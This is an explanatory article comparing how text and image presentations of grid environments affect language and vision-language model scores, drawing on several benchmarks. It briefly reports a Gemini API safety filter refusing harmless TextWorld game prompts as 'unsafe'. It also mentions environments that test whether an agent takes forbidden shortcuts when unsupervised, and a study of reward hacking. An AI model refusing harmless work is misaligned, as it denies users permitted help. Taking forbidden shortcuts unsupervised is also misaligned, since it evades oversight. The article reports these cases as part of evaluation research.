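# Text or images: how the way a grid environment is shown to a language model changes its measured ability

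## How a model sees and acts in a grid environment

A grid environment is a task that an agent plays turn by turn on a board of cells, such as a maze, a sliding puzzle or a simple game. Researchers use grid environments to test language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also take in images. They must choose how to show the board (for example, as rows of characters, a list of coordinates, a few sentences or a picture), what to call the moves, which moves to list each turn and what form the reply must take. These four choices (observation format, action vocabulary, answer options and answer format) make up the interface.

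The interface can change a model's score substantially. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the same mazes as text and as images. It solved 84.4% of them from text and 46.7% from images.

### One turn of play

In one example, an agent (A) on a board of five rows and five columns has to fetch a key (K), pass through a locked door (D) and reach a goal (G). A wall (#) divides the board, and dots mark empty floor.

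```
. . # . G
. . # . .
A . D . .
. . # . .
K . # . .
```

The agent picks up the key by stepping on it, and the door opens if the agent has the key. The shortest solution takes ten moves: two down to the key, four to the doorway and four to the goal. The first move goes like this.

1. The environment holds a state, meaning the full condition of the board at that moment. The state covers where everything is and also whether the agent holds the key (it doesn't yet).
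2. The harness, which is the program around the model, turns the state into an observation. Here that is the text grid above.
3. The harness builds a prompt from the rules, a legend for the symbols, the available moves, the required answer format, perhaps some earlier turns, and the observation.
4. The model writes a reply, for instance a few lines of reasoning followed by {"action": "down"}.
5. The harness parses the reply: it looks for the action and ignores the rest.
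6. The environment applies the move, and the agent goes down one cell. A move to the left would have run into the edge and changed nothing.
7. The board is now in a new state, and the loop starts again.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents using the standard formalism, which separates state from observation. A transition function determines the next state from the current state and the action, and a separate observation function determines what the agent receives. The agent chooses its action from its history of observations, actions and rewards, and never has direct access to the state.

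A prompt involves many small decisions, any of which another team could reasonably have made differently. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) prints one prompt in full. The prompt has a legend, a coordinate convention and a table of move codes (0 for down, 1 for right, 2 for up, 3 for left). The model must give its move as both a word and a number so that the harness can check one against the other. A simple pattern search finds the answer even if the model adds other text around it. The prompt includes only the current and previous maps, because longer histories made the models loop.

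### Why grids, and a study that had to pick a format

Grids let researchers score a model exactly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point out that the rules are short and explicit, the same move always has the same effect, and a solver can work out the right answer for every board, so researchers can check each step a model takes as well as the final result. New boards also take very little effort to generate. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) uses grids because they are easy to write as text and simple enough to study closely, and because researchers can make them harder at will, for example by adding a key.

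One program can draw the same grid state in several ways, which is the property that matters most for comparing interfaces. The benchmark *Agentick* (2026) offers five formats for every task, but most studies have to pick one format. The AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, are nine small environments for testing whether a learning agent behaves safely, for instance whether it takes a forbidden shortcut when nobody is supervising. Each observation comes as a grid of integers for simple learning algorithms, as characters, and as a coloured picture for people. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) chose the characters for running language models on these environments because, they argued, language models handle structured text well. They cited the high score of OpenAI's o3 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, which o3 had received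 as text.

That choice is sensible, but it rests on precedent, and it affects what the study measures. In one episode, GPT-5-mini had to get past a row of lava. It moved along below the row, reasoned that it had reached the clear gap to the right of the lava, and moved up. It had miscounted its column and was still below a lava tile, so it died. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the model's trouble mapping characters to columns, but someone who saw only the reward might have mistaken it for recklessness.

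### Four versions of the same board

The five-by-five board also fits into a coordinate list. With positions as (row, column), counting from (0, 0) at the top left:

```
agent (2,0)   key (4,0)   door (2,2)   goal (0,4)
walls (0,2) (1,2) (3,2) (4,2)
all other cells of the 5-by-5 board are empty
```

A prose description of the grid might read: "The board has five rows and five columns. A wall fills the middle column, except for a locked door in the middle row. You are at the left end of the middle row. The key is in the bottom left corner and the goal is in the top right corner." An image of the grid would show a square of twenty-five tiles, with a small figure at the left edge, a key below it, a brick wall down the middle with a door in it, and a flag in the top right corner.

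Each of these four representations contains enough information to produce the other three. The cognitive scientists Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, called such representations informationally equivalent: "Each could be constructed from the information in the other." That information includes the coordinate convention, which differs between papers. Sandfuchs and colleagues count rows and columns from the top left, while Sasso and colleagues write [x, y] from the bottom left. Under the second convention, the list above would put the key in the bottom right corner and the goal in the top left.

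Now suppose the agent faces right and the prose reports only what lies straight ahead: "There is a locked door two steps in front of you." The key and the goal have dropped out. Even a reader who knew the walls, the agent's position and the fact that the key is on the near side would have eight cells left for the key and ten for the goal, so eighty boards fit the sentence. Existing benchmarks contain milder cases. BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, includes the room-navigation game BabyAI, and its prose there lists only the objects in view, with positions relative to the agent, as Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, describe. A low score on such prose may reflect missing information, and a comparison with a full picture of the room would then be unfair to the text. (If the harness keeps earlier turns in the prompt, a key that was in view before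 is still there for the model to find.)

A text grid can leave out information about the agent in ways that are easy to miss. Once the agent has picked up the key, the letter K disappears, and the grid looks like one that never had a key. The harness has to add a line that lists what the agent is carrying. Creus Castanyer and colleagues show inventory and health in a separate display beside the grid. The letter A also doesn't show which way the agent faces, though a drawn figure could. Direction doesn't matter on this board, but it would if the moves were "turn left" and "go forward".

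Two representations can contain the same information without being equally easy to use. Larkin and Simon's stricter notion, computational equivalence, also requires that whatever a reader can infer easily and quickly from one, the reader can infer easily and quickly from the other. This depends on the reader as well as the representation. In their example, a strong chess player sees an open file at once, while a beginner sees some empty squares. So whether text or images are easier to use may depend on the model. It may also depend on the kind of text. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that in the survival game Craftax, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.4% of the maximum reward over five episodes with a character grid, 3.7% with pixels and 0.3% with the game's own text descriptions.

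### What reaches the model

A language model receives a text grid as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes, whereas a person sees a small picture. If each cell of the example becomes one token and each line break another, the agent and the door, two cells apart in a row, are two tokens apart. The agent and the key, also two cells apart but in a column, are twelve tokens apart. The distance between cells in a column grows with the width of the grid. In a 64-by-64 grid written row by row, vertical neighbours are 64 values apart, or 65 with one separator per row, the layout that *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) formalises.

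A model that reads a grid as text has to recover the second dimension from the line breaks. A cell's row is the number of line breaks before it, and its column is its offset within the line. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes feeding these two numbers to the model directly, since the usual one-dimensional input leaves them implicit. Tokens also don't always match cells. In the grids of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), the tokenizer gave each letter its own token when there were spaces between letters, but merged letters into small chunks when there weren't. A model then has to work out where a character sits inside a merged token before it can count columns, a difficulty that *SubTokenTest* (2026) builds into its tasks. Writing a row as ". . # . G" instead of "..#.G" may therefore affect how well a model reads the grid.

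Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, use the term "serialization friction" for the general problem that converting a grid to a sequence keeps every entry but makes adjacency and column alignment implicit. They trained two related models, one on text and one on images, to transpose matrices. On 20 by 20 matrices, the text model got 0.8% right and the image model got 90.8% right, the opposite of the maze result above. Because these were small models trained for that one task, the results show that text can be the worse format but show little about how often it is worse.

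Images bring a different difficulty because a vision-language model's vision encoder, the part that processes pictures, cuts the image into square patches that may not line up with the grid's cells. It then turns each patch into a list of numbers. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 512-by-512-pixel images and 16-by-16-pixel patches, which makes 32 patches along each side. If the five-by-five board fills an image of that size, each cell is 102.4 pixels wide, or 6.4 patches. None of the lines between cells falls on a line between patches, so a patch on the border of the door also contains some floor or wall. If the image were 480 pixels wide and high, each cell would be exactly six patches wide and the lines would coincide.

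With cells this large the overlap is probably harmless, but on a 64-by-64 board at 512 pixels, four cells share every patch. Zhang, Li and colleagues recovered a cell's colour from the encoder's output more accurately when the cell lay wholly inside a patch than when a patch edge ran through it. The same board can therefore be harder for a model to read at one image size than at a slightly different one, even though a person would hardly notice the change.

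### What a score belongs to

People tend to speak of a model's score on a benchmark. But the model never met the benchmark except through some interface, so it is more accurate to write the score as

S(model, interface, tasks)

meaning the average result when that model plays those tasks through that interface. Similar notation is already in use: Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H. The harness includes more than the interface, such as the amount of history it keeps and what it does about errors, and S is only informative about the interface if those things stay fixed.

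The text-image gap follows directly:

text-image gap = S(model, text interface, tasks) − S(model, image interface, tasks)

The two interfaces should differ only in the observation format. Zhang, Tan and colleagues, who call this quantity the visual cost, came close to that by using the same boards, the same information and identical prompts apart from the sentence describing the input. Their results show why S needs all three arguments. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the gap was 37.7 points on the mazes but only 7.6 on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, when the model had to give its whole plan in one reply. The Sokoban gap was smaller because the model solved just 8.9% of the levels from text, so images could lower its score by at most 8.9 points, and not because it read the images better. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing Sokoban a few moves at a time, the gap was −3.1 points, which is within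 the margin of error of zero.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness, the program around a model, affects performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agree across different harnesses, and found agreement ranging from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. On the coding tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in which tasks three models solved, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. It therefore seems wrong to say that the harness always matters more than the model. None of these figures comes from a grid environment, so the harness's effect there has to be measured directly.

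### Where a turn can fail

A model can lose a game because it misreads the board, chooses a bad move or expresses its choice incorrectly. These failures call for different remedies, but the loss alone doesn't show which one occurred. On the five-by-five board, a model might misread the position of the key and go to the wrong corner. It might read the board correctly but walk straight to the locked door because it forgot the rule or didn't plan ahead. Or it might choose "down" but write the code for "right".

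To separate errors in reading the board from errors in choosing a move, Zhang, Tan and colleagues asked models smaller questions about the same boards, such as the coordinates of a marked cell or the result of a single move. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking got the result of a move wrong from an image, 78% of the time it had also misplaced the player at the start, so it was mostly applying the rules to the wrong board. The errors of the larger Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct are harder to classify. It was near chance on this question even with a text grid, but scored 98.3% when the prompt described in words what the two cells ahead of the player contained. It could apply the rule but couldn't find the relevant cells in the grid, which is a kind of reading failure that occurs even without an image.

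A model can also misreport a grid that its vision encoder has captured correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked models to copy coloured grids out as numbers. With three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing at 12 by 12. But a small network trained on the output of the same model's vision encoder recovered every cell at 32 by 32.

A model that can solve a task may still score poorly if it fails to output a valid action. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking at first produced no valid actions because it hit the length limit before it finished reasoning. After they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, it had the best result of the four models on several of the environments. The same model making the same mistakes will also get a different score depending on whether the harness responds to an unusable reply by asking again, skipping the turn or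 ending the game.

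## Adding a picture to a text description: BALROG and Gym-V

*BALROG* gave an early sign in November 2024 that adding pictures can hurt performance. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) had language models play six games, and most of the models that accept images did worse when the harness sent a picture of the game along with the text. They concluded that reliable decision-making from vision was far out of reach. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because no model played from pictures alone.

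### The games and the two conditions

| Game | What the agent does | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows an instruction such as "open the yellow door" | Objects in view and their positions relative to the agent |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and stays alive | Health, inventory, and nearby things with distance and compass direction |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by pushing word blocks that set the rules | The rules in force and the objects' positions relative to the player |
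| MiniHack | Crosses mazes, fights in corridors and pushes boulders | A prose description and a map in characters |
| NetHack | Descends through a huge and very difficult dungeon | A prose description and a map in characters |
| TextWorld | Explores a house, finds objects and cooks | The game's own prose (it has no pictures) |

Most of this text comes from wrappers, programs that turn a game's internal state into words. In Crafter, for example, the wrapper might report a tree three steps to the north-west. The model sees up to 16 observations, along with the moves it made, and replies with its next action in words.

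In the vision-language condition, the harness added one picture of the current state. Earlier turns stayed in text because images were expensive to process. The example commands in the balrog-ai repository use the text-only condition, with 16 observations.

### Which models got worse

Each game is scored from 0 to 100. TextWorld has no pictures, so the vision-language average covers only the other five games, and a fair comparison uses the text average for those same five. The averages below, in percent with standard errors, come from the paper's per-game tables. The last column uses unrounded figures.

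| Model | Text, six games | Text, five games | Text and picture, five games | Change on the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 30.8 ± 2.1 | 35.5 ± 2.0 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 ± 1.5 | 30.9 ± 1.5 | 22.6 ± 1.4 | −8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 ± 1.4 | 30.5 ± 1.6 | 21.0 ± 1.6 | −9.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 ± 1.2 | 25.2 ± 1.4 | 25.8 ± 1.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 ± 1.4 | 18.4 ± 1.5 | 15.4 ± 1.3 | −3.0 |
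| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 18.9 ± 1.7 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 ± 1.4 | 17.6 ± 1.6 | 14.9 ± 1.4 | −2.6 |

The scores of GPT-4o and the two Llama models clearly fell, by four to five times the standard error of the difference. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored lower, but their drops could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score stayed about the same.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best text average at 32.64%, did better with pictures added. The gain is only about 1.6 standard errors, and much of it comes from BabyAI, where the reported errors imply that Claude won 34 of 50 episodes with text alone and 41 of 50 with pictures. The paper's summary table has different figures for four of the seven models, apparently from earlier runs. In that table, Claude scores about the same with text alone (29.98%) and with pictures added (29.08%). The pictures don't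 seem to have hurt Claude, but it is less certain that they helped.

The averages also understate the largest drops. No model scored above 1.6% on NetHack, so scores on that game, one of the five, could barely fall. Adding the picture lowered GPT-4o's score from 77.6% to 62.0% on BabyAI and from 33.7% to 18.6% on Baba Is AI.

### Why the drop suggests interference

The text stayed the same when the picture was added, so a player who ignored the picture should have scored about the same. In Baba Is AI, the picture even added information, since the text doesn't give the edges of the board. GPT-4o's score still fell, probably because the picture interfered with its use of the text. The model may have misread the picture and relied on that reading instead of the correct description.

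NetHack is an exception because the picture replaced the character map, and MiniHack, which shares NetHack's wrapper, may be another. Even without these two games, GPT-4o's score falls when the picture is added, from 48.1% to 35.8% on the remaining three.

In the notation for scores, BALROG measured

effect of adding a picture = S(model, text and picture, tasks) − S(model, text, tasks)

whereas the text-image gap compares text alone with images alone. Knowing one of these doesn't give you the other. Suppose GPT-4o ignored the text whenever it had a picture. Then its 22.6% would be close to what it could score from pictures alone. But suppose it relied mainly on the text and the picture occasionally misled it. Then its score from pictures alone could be near zero. The same 22.6% fits both.

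Gemini 1.5 Pro's steady scores are just as ambiguous, because the model may have interpreted the pictures well or ignored them. A model that couldn't process images would score the same when the harness added a picture, and by this measure it would look more robust than GPT-4o.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that pictures may interfere because vision-language models learn mostly from captioned natural images, which look very different from grids of tiles, and are trained more to describe images than to act on them. They tested part of this explanation by redrawing Crafter with 3D models and textures from Minecraft, which the vision-language models had probably seen often on the web. Six of the seven vision-language models scored lower with the new pictures, and Claude's score fell from 37.3% to 25.5%. This is evidence against unfamiliar textures being the main cause, although a 3D scene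 may also make it harder to count steps between objects.

A blank or irrelevant picture would have been a useful control. If it lowered scores by the same amount, the cause would be having any image in the prompt, and otherwise it would be something the model read or misread in the original picture.

### Low scores with other causes

When a reply contains no valid action, the BALROG harness tells the model so, plays a default move (such as doing nothing or going north) and logs the event. This keeps the game going, but the default move counts as part of the model's play. On the five-by-five board with the key and the door, the agent starts two cells above the key. Suppose the model correctly decides to go down, but replies "descend" when the only valid word is "down". If the default is a move up, the agent ends the turn three cells from the key instead of one. Someone watching the game might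 blame this on the model's planning or its reading of the board.

Default moves could also explain part of the effect of pictures. If a picture makes a model more likely to describe the scene instead of naming an action, its score will fall even if it reads the picture correctly. Comparing the number of invalid replies with and without pictures would test this, but the paper's score tables don't include those counts.

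A safety filter caused a more extreme error. Google's API for the Gemini models often refused to return replies to TextWorld prompts, which it flagged as "unsafe" although the games contained nothing dangerous. Paglieri and colleagues couldn't complete a full round, so they recorded both Gemini models as 0%. Claude scored 42.1% on TextWorld and GPT-4o 39.3%, but the Gemini zeros reflect the API's refusals rather than the models' ability to navigate a house or follow a recipe.

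That zero lowers Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average from 25.2% over five games to 21.0% over six. The published average with pictures, 25.8%, covers only the five games, so comparing the two published averages makes pictures appear to add almost five points. On the same five games, they add about half a point.

### Adding text to a picture

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) instead added text to a picture. Gym-V is a collection of 179 environments shown as images, for training and testing vision-language models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One version of the model received only the picture, while the other also received a caption describing the state.

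Gym-V compared the two on four tasks. In Largest Island, the model sees a grid of land and water and must give the area of the largest connected piece of land. In Longest Path, it sees a network of points joined by weighted arrows and must find the route with the greatest total weight without visiting any point twice. The other two, Minesweeper and FrozenLake (crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole), are games that last several turns.

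Captions helped on all four tasks. The difference was greatest on Longest Path, where the model with only the picture made little progress during training, while the model with captions quickly came close to the best possible score. On Largest Island, captions led to higher scores. On the two games, the model with captions learned faster and finished with higher scores.

In Longest Path, the two versions began as the same model and had the same problem to solve. The model could learn to find the route once the network was described in words, so its main obstacle without the text was probably reading the network from the picture.

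Meng and colleagues froze the vision encoder during training, which made that obstacle harder to overcome because training could change how the model used the encoder's output but couldn't improve the output itself. Training the encoder as well might have reduced the difference. The comparison also has no version with captions alone, so it doesn't show whether the picture still helped once the model had the caption.

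The two studies fit together neatly on paper. Write T for a model's score with text alone, I for its score with the picture alone and B for its score with both. BALROG measured B − T, and Gym-V measured B − I. The text-image gap is

T − I = (B − I) − (B − T)

so a study that measured both differences for the same model on the same tasks would have the gap as well. Subtracting BALROG's numbers from Gym-V's wouldn't work, because the models and tasks differ, and because Gym-V's models had trained on the tasks while BALROG's hadn't. The more direct route is to replace the picture with characters, as the benchmark VisGym does.

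Meng and colleagues also varied other parts of the prompt. In Sokoban, the model barely improved when it saw only the current picture, but it learned well when the prompt also included the last few turns. They suggest that without those turns it couldn't tell which pushes had left a box stuck. Removing the rules from the prompt mostly prevented learning in Sokoban and lowered scores in FrozenLake and the number puzzle 2048. In Minesweeper, however, the model did better without the rules. Meng and colleagues guess that the rules distracted it from the numbers on the board or made it too cautious. So extra text can also hurt performance, and the interference seen in BALROG may not be limited to pictures.

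### Newer models

BALROG's published comparison covers models from 2024, now several generations old. The leaderboard has continued to take new entries, and the research group Epoch AI republishes its scores. But Epoch AI's *BALROG* page describes the observations behind those scores as text, so they can't show whether adding a picture still lowers performance. Comparing separate leaderboard entries would also be risky. Paglieri and colleagues let submitters change the length of the history and use their own prompting strategies, so two entries for one model could differ in much more than the picture.

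Newer models read pictures better, but progress was uneven. Meng and colleagues tested models on Gym-V's single-turn tasks without training them on those tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 44.5 out of 100, against 24.3 for the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On six small grid worlds seen from above, with no memory of earlier turns, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored below zero, which is possible because the scoring penalizes mistakes such as stepping into a hazard.

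Those scores come from pictures without captions. A model that reads pictures better might still score lower with a picture and a good description than with the description alone, so it's unclear whether the drop persists in models from 2025 and 2026. Running one of them on BALROG's five games with and without the picture, keeping everything else the same, would show whether the drop persists in that model.

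## The same puzzle as an image and as characters: VisGym, iVISPAR and Sokoban

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 17 environments for vision-language models, including puzzles, mazes and robot-arm tasks. It normally shows the state as an image, but the researchers replaced the images with characters to compare the two formats directly. BALROG and Gym-V did not make this comparison, because BALROG added pictures to text and Gym-V added text to pictures.

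### Four puzzles redrawn in characters

Wang and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could draw in characters.

| Task | What the model must do | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 2D | Reach a target square in a maze seen from above | 9 by 9 cells | 11 by 11 cells |
| Sliding Block | Slide blocks into a target layout | 30 shuffling moves | 90 shuffling moves |
| Patch Reassembly | Place pieces so that they fill a grid exactly | 5 pieces, 6 by 6 cells | 6 pieces, 8 by 8 cells |
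| Matchstick Equation | Move matches to make a false equation true | 1 change to repair | 2 changes to repair |

Each turn, the model replies with a short command such as ('move', 2), where 2 means left. It has 20 steps on the easy version and 30 on the hard one, and VisGym's evaluation runs 70 episodes for each task and difficulty. The comparison covered two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct and GLM-4.5V. The instructions changed slightly with the format. In Patch Reassembly, for instance, the picture marks a piece's reference cell with the piece's number, while the text marks it with an asterisk.

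GPT-5 did much better with characters than with images on most of the tasks, often succeeding at three to four times the rate. Wang and colleagues infer that its main difficulty was reading the picture rather than planning over many steps. That seems right for those tasks, since the route through a maze is equally long in both formats.

The gain may have been smaller in percentage points than the ratio suggests. The 12 models in VisGym's main evaluation averaged below 5% success on Sliding Block and around 1% on Patch Reassembly. GPT-5 solved 26.4% of easy episodes across all 17 environments, according to the VisGym project page. If a model's success rate rose from 5% to 15% with 70 episodes in each format, it would triple, but the difference would be only about two standard errors.

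Characters helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on one task, hurt it on one and made no significant difference on two, which Wang and colleagues call mixed results. The task where characters hurt must be Matchstick Equation, because all four models did worse with characters there. Gemini also had less to gain from characters, because it was already better than GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-235B on Maze 2D and Sliding Block in the main evaluation, which used pictures. Wang and colleagues credit this to its stronger low-level perception.

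The two open-weight models struggled in both formats. With such low scores, there was little room for a gap.

Wang and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4.1, to label what went wrong in each episode. Except in Matchstick Equation, models given characters were much less likely than models given images to repeat the same action over and over. Perhaps characters made it easier to detect that the action had changed nothing.

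### When the text is hard to read

On Matchstick Equation, all four models did substantially better with the picture than with the text. The text version drew the equation in the style of figlet, a program that builds large letters out of keyboard characters. Wang and colleagues think the irregular shapes and spacing probably distorted the digits, and cite earlier evidence that language models struggle with such drawings.

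The digits below are simpler and more regular than figlet's, but they show the problem.

```
 _     _     _
|_     _|   |_|
 _|    _|    _|
```

The three digits are 5, 3 and 9. The 5 and the 3 differ only in whether the vertical stroke on the middle line is on the left or the right. A person sees this at once, but a language model receives the top line of all three digits, then the middle line, then the bottom line, so it has to gather the parts of each digit from three places and align them by counting spaces. Each character is only part of a digit, so misreading one can change the number, whereas in a text grid of a maze each character stands for a whole cell and misreading one misplaces a single wall.

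The text could have listed the matches instead. VisGym numbers each digit's seven match positions from 0 to 6, and the model uses these numbers in its moves. With the positions numbered in the usual a-to-g order of seven-segment displays, the 5 above has matches in positions 0, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the 3 has them in positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, so moving the match from position 5 to position 1 turns the 5 into a 3.

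Such a list would contain the same information as the picture, without any shapes to recognise. It would also remove a step, since a player who looks at the picture has to translate each stroke into its number. GPT-5 might do better with the list than with the picture. If so, whether text or images gave the higher score on this task would depend on which text version the researchers wrote.

### Written feedback as a hidden text channel

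After each move in VisGym's image condition, the harness also sends a line of text giving the result, such as "Cannot move into a wall", and the number of steps left. A model can therefore learn where some walls are without reading the image.

Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have relied on this in one episode of Maze 2D. It started near the bottom right, with the target at the top left, and made 19 moves before it stopped. Eight of them ran into walls, although the picture showed every wall. After most collisions it wrote that the way was blocked and tried another direction. Two of the eight repeated moves that had already failed from the same cell.

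Wang and colleagues tested how much models depend on the feedback by removing it from the picture versions of four tasks: Maze 2D, Sliding Block, Matchstick Equation and Maze 3D, which shows a maze from the inside. Every model's average score fell.

For example, suppose the agent on the five-by-five board with the key and the door goes right, then up, and then tries to go right again into the wall. With feedback, the model reads that the last move failed, but without it, the model has to detect that the last two pictures are identical. If it misses this, it will place the agent one cell too far right and plan its next moves from there.

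An image condition with written feedback is therefore partly a text condition, so it probably understates the gap between text and images. The text condition includes the same feedback, but a model that can read the walls from a text grid needs it less. Wang and colleagues didn't remove the feedback from the text versions, so it's unclear how much the gap would grow without it. Another useful control would be to keep the feedback and hide the board, which would show how far a model can get on feedback alone.

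Models did better on average with feedback, but they often gave up after reading that their moves were invalid. On Matchstick Equation, for example, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B wrote "Twelve illegal moves. I give up." and stopped at step 13 of 30. Models gave up less often when the feedback was removed.

### Flat pictures, 3D pictures and text

Models can also do better with images than with text when the text layout has no obvious flaws. In *iVISPAR*, Mayer, Ballout and colleagues (2025) asked models to slide coloured shapes on a four-by-four board, one cell at a time, into a goal arrangement. The commands were in plain words, such as "move blue sphere right".

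The 300 boards had between 2 and 11 shapes and shortest solutions of 2 to 11 moves, with three boards for each combination. Six models played every board in three formats: a 3D scene, a 2D view from above and a text description. An episode ended after 20 actions. The table gives the percentage of boards each model solved in each format, and the gap between text and each kind of image.

| Model | 3D | 2D | Text | Text minus 2D | Text minus 3D |
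|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.7 | 89.7 | 45.3 | −44.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | −26.0 | +8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 37.3 | 6.0 | −31.3 | −3.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.7 | 9.4 | 19.3 | +9.9 | +17.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 22.7 | +21.3 | +22.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | +13.7 | +14.7 |

Mayer and colleagues conclude that models generally do better with 2D pictures than with text. The averages support this (31.1% for 2D and 21.7% for text), but only the three proprietary models did best with 2D pictures. The three open-weight models did best with text.

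Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash do better with pictures or text depends on the kind of picture. Claude solved far more boards from 2D pictures than from text, but fewer from 3D pictures than from text. A study that tested only one kind of picture would have drawn a conclusion about images in general that the other kind contradicts.

BALROG also tested GPT-4o. The model's average score fell when BALROG added pictures to the text, but here it solved six times as many boards from 2D pictures as from text. Its general ability with images can't explain both results, so the task and the way the researchers presented it must matter too.

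The pictures in iVISPAR included text labels with chess-style coordinates, and models used them. For example, one model gave a green cylinder's position as d2. Reading a cell's name from a label is easier than counting rows and columns. But the models had to detect failed moves themselves. The prompt told them to compare the previous picture with the current one to find out why a move hadn't worked.

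Mayer and colleagues suggest that the models did well in 2D because their training included 2D spatial tasks. They also found that adding shapes hurt performance more when the boards were shown as pictures, while longer solutions hurt it more when the boards were given as text. So a set of boards with many shapes and short solutions would favour text, and a set with few shapes and long solutions would favour pictures.

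For the benchmark's human baseline, thirty people played the 3D version on the same boards, typing the same kind of commands as the models. They did better than every model, but they could remember the whole episode, whereas the models saw only the last two steps. They did not play the 2D version, so there is no human score to compare with Claude's 89.7% there.

### Sokoban and MiniGrid with newer models

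The models in iVISPAR date from 2024 and those in VisGym's comparison from 2025. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in September 2026, as a control in a study of teamwork. Each agent has a planner, which sets a short-term goal, and an actor, which chooses the moves. These can be two models or one model in two roles. Both also report a few facts about the current board, and Li and colleagues wanted to know how often their reports conflict. To check whether poor vision was the only cause of these conflicts, they ran the same levels with text in place of screenshots.

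A program generated the text from the recorded board. For Sokoban, it produced a character map with # for walls, $ for boxes, ? for targets and @ for the player. For MiniGrid, a family of small room-navigation tasks that here includes BabyAI, it described the visible objects, the doors and the direction the agent was facing. The text didn't directly answer the report questions. The instructions, limits and kind of history stayed the same, and the models answered without extended thinking. Here too, the image condition contained some text, because the MiniGrid prompt gave the mission and the agent's direction in words.

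In each format, Li and colleagues gave every pair of models eight attempts at each of 200 Sokoban levels and 150 MiniGrid levels, for a total of 2,800 attempts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage of the actor's reports that were correct in every field.

| Planner | Actor | Success, images | Success, text | Actor's reports correct, images | Actor's reports correct, text |
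|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 95.9 | 76.4 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.2 | 72.1 | 37.5 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 90.4 | 42.4 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 85.7 | 45.4 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.2 | 78.8 | 24.1 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 67.8 | 85.8 | 42.0 | 98.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 23.4 | 42.1 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
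| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.6 | 15.0 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 12.9 | 63.6 | 24.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 21.7 | 1.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-4B | 1.7 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 20.8 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
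| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

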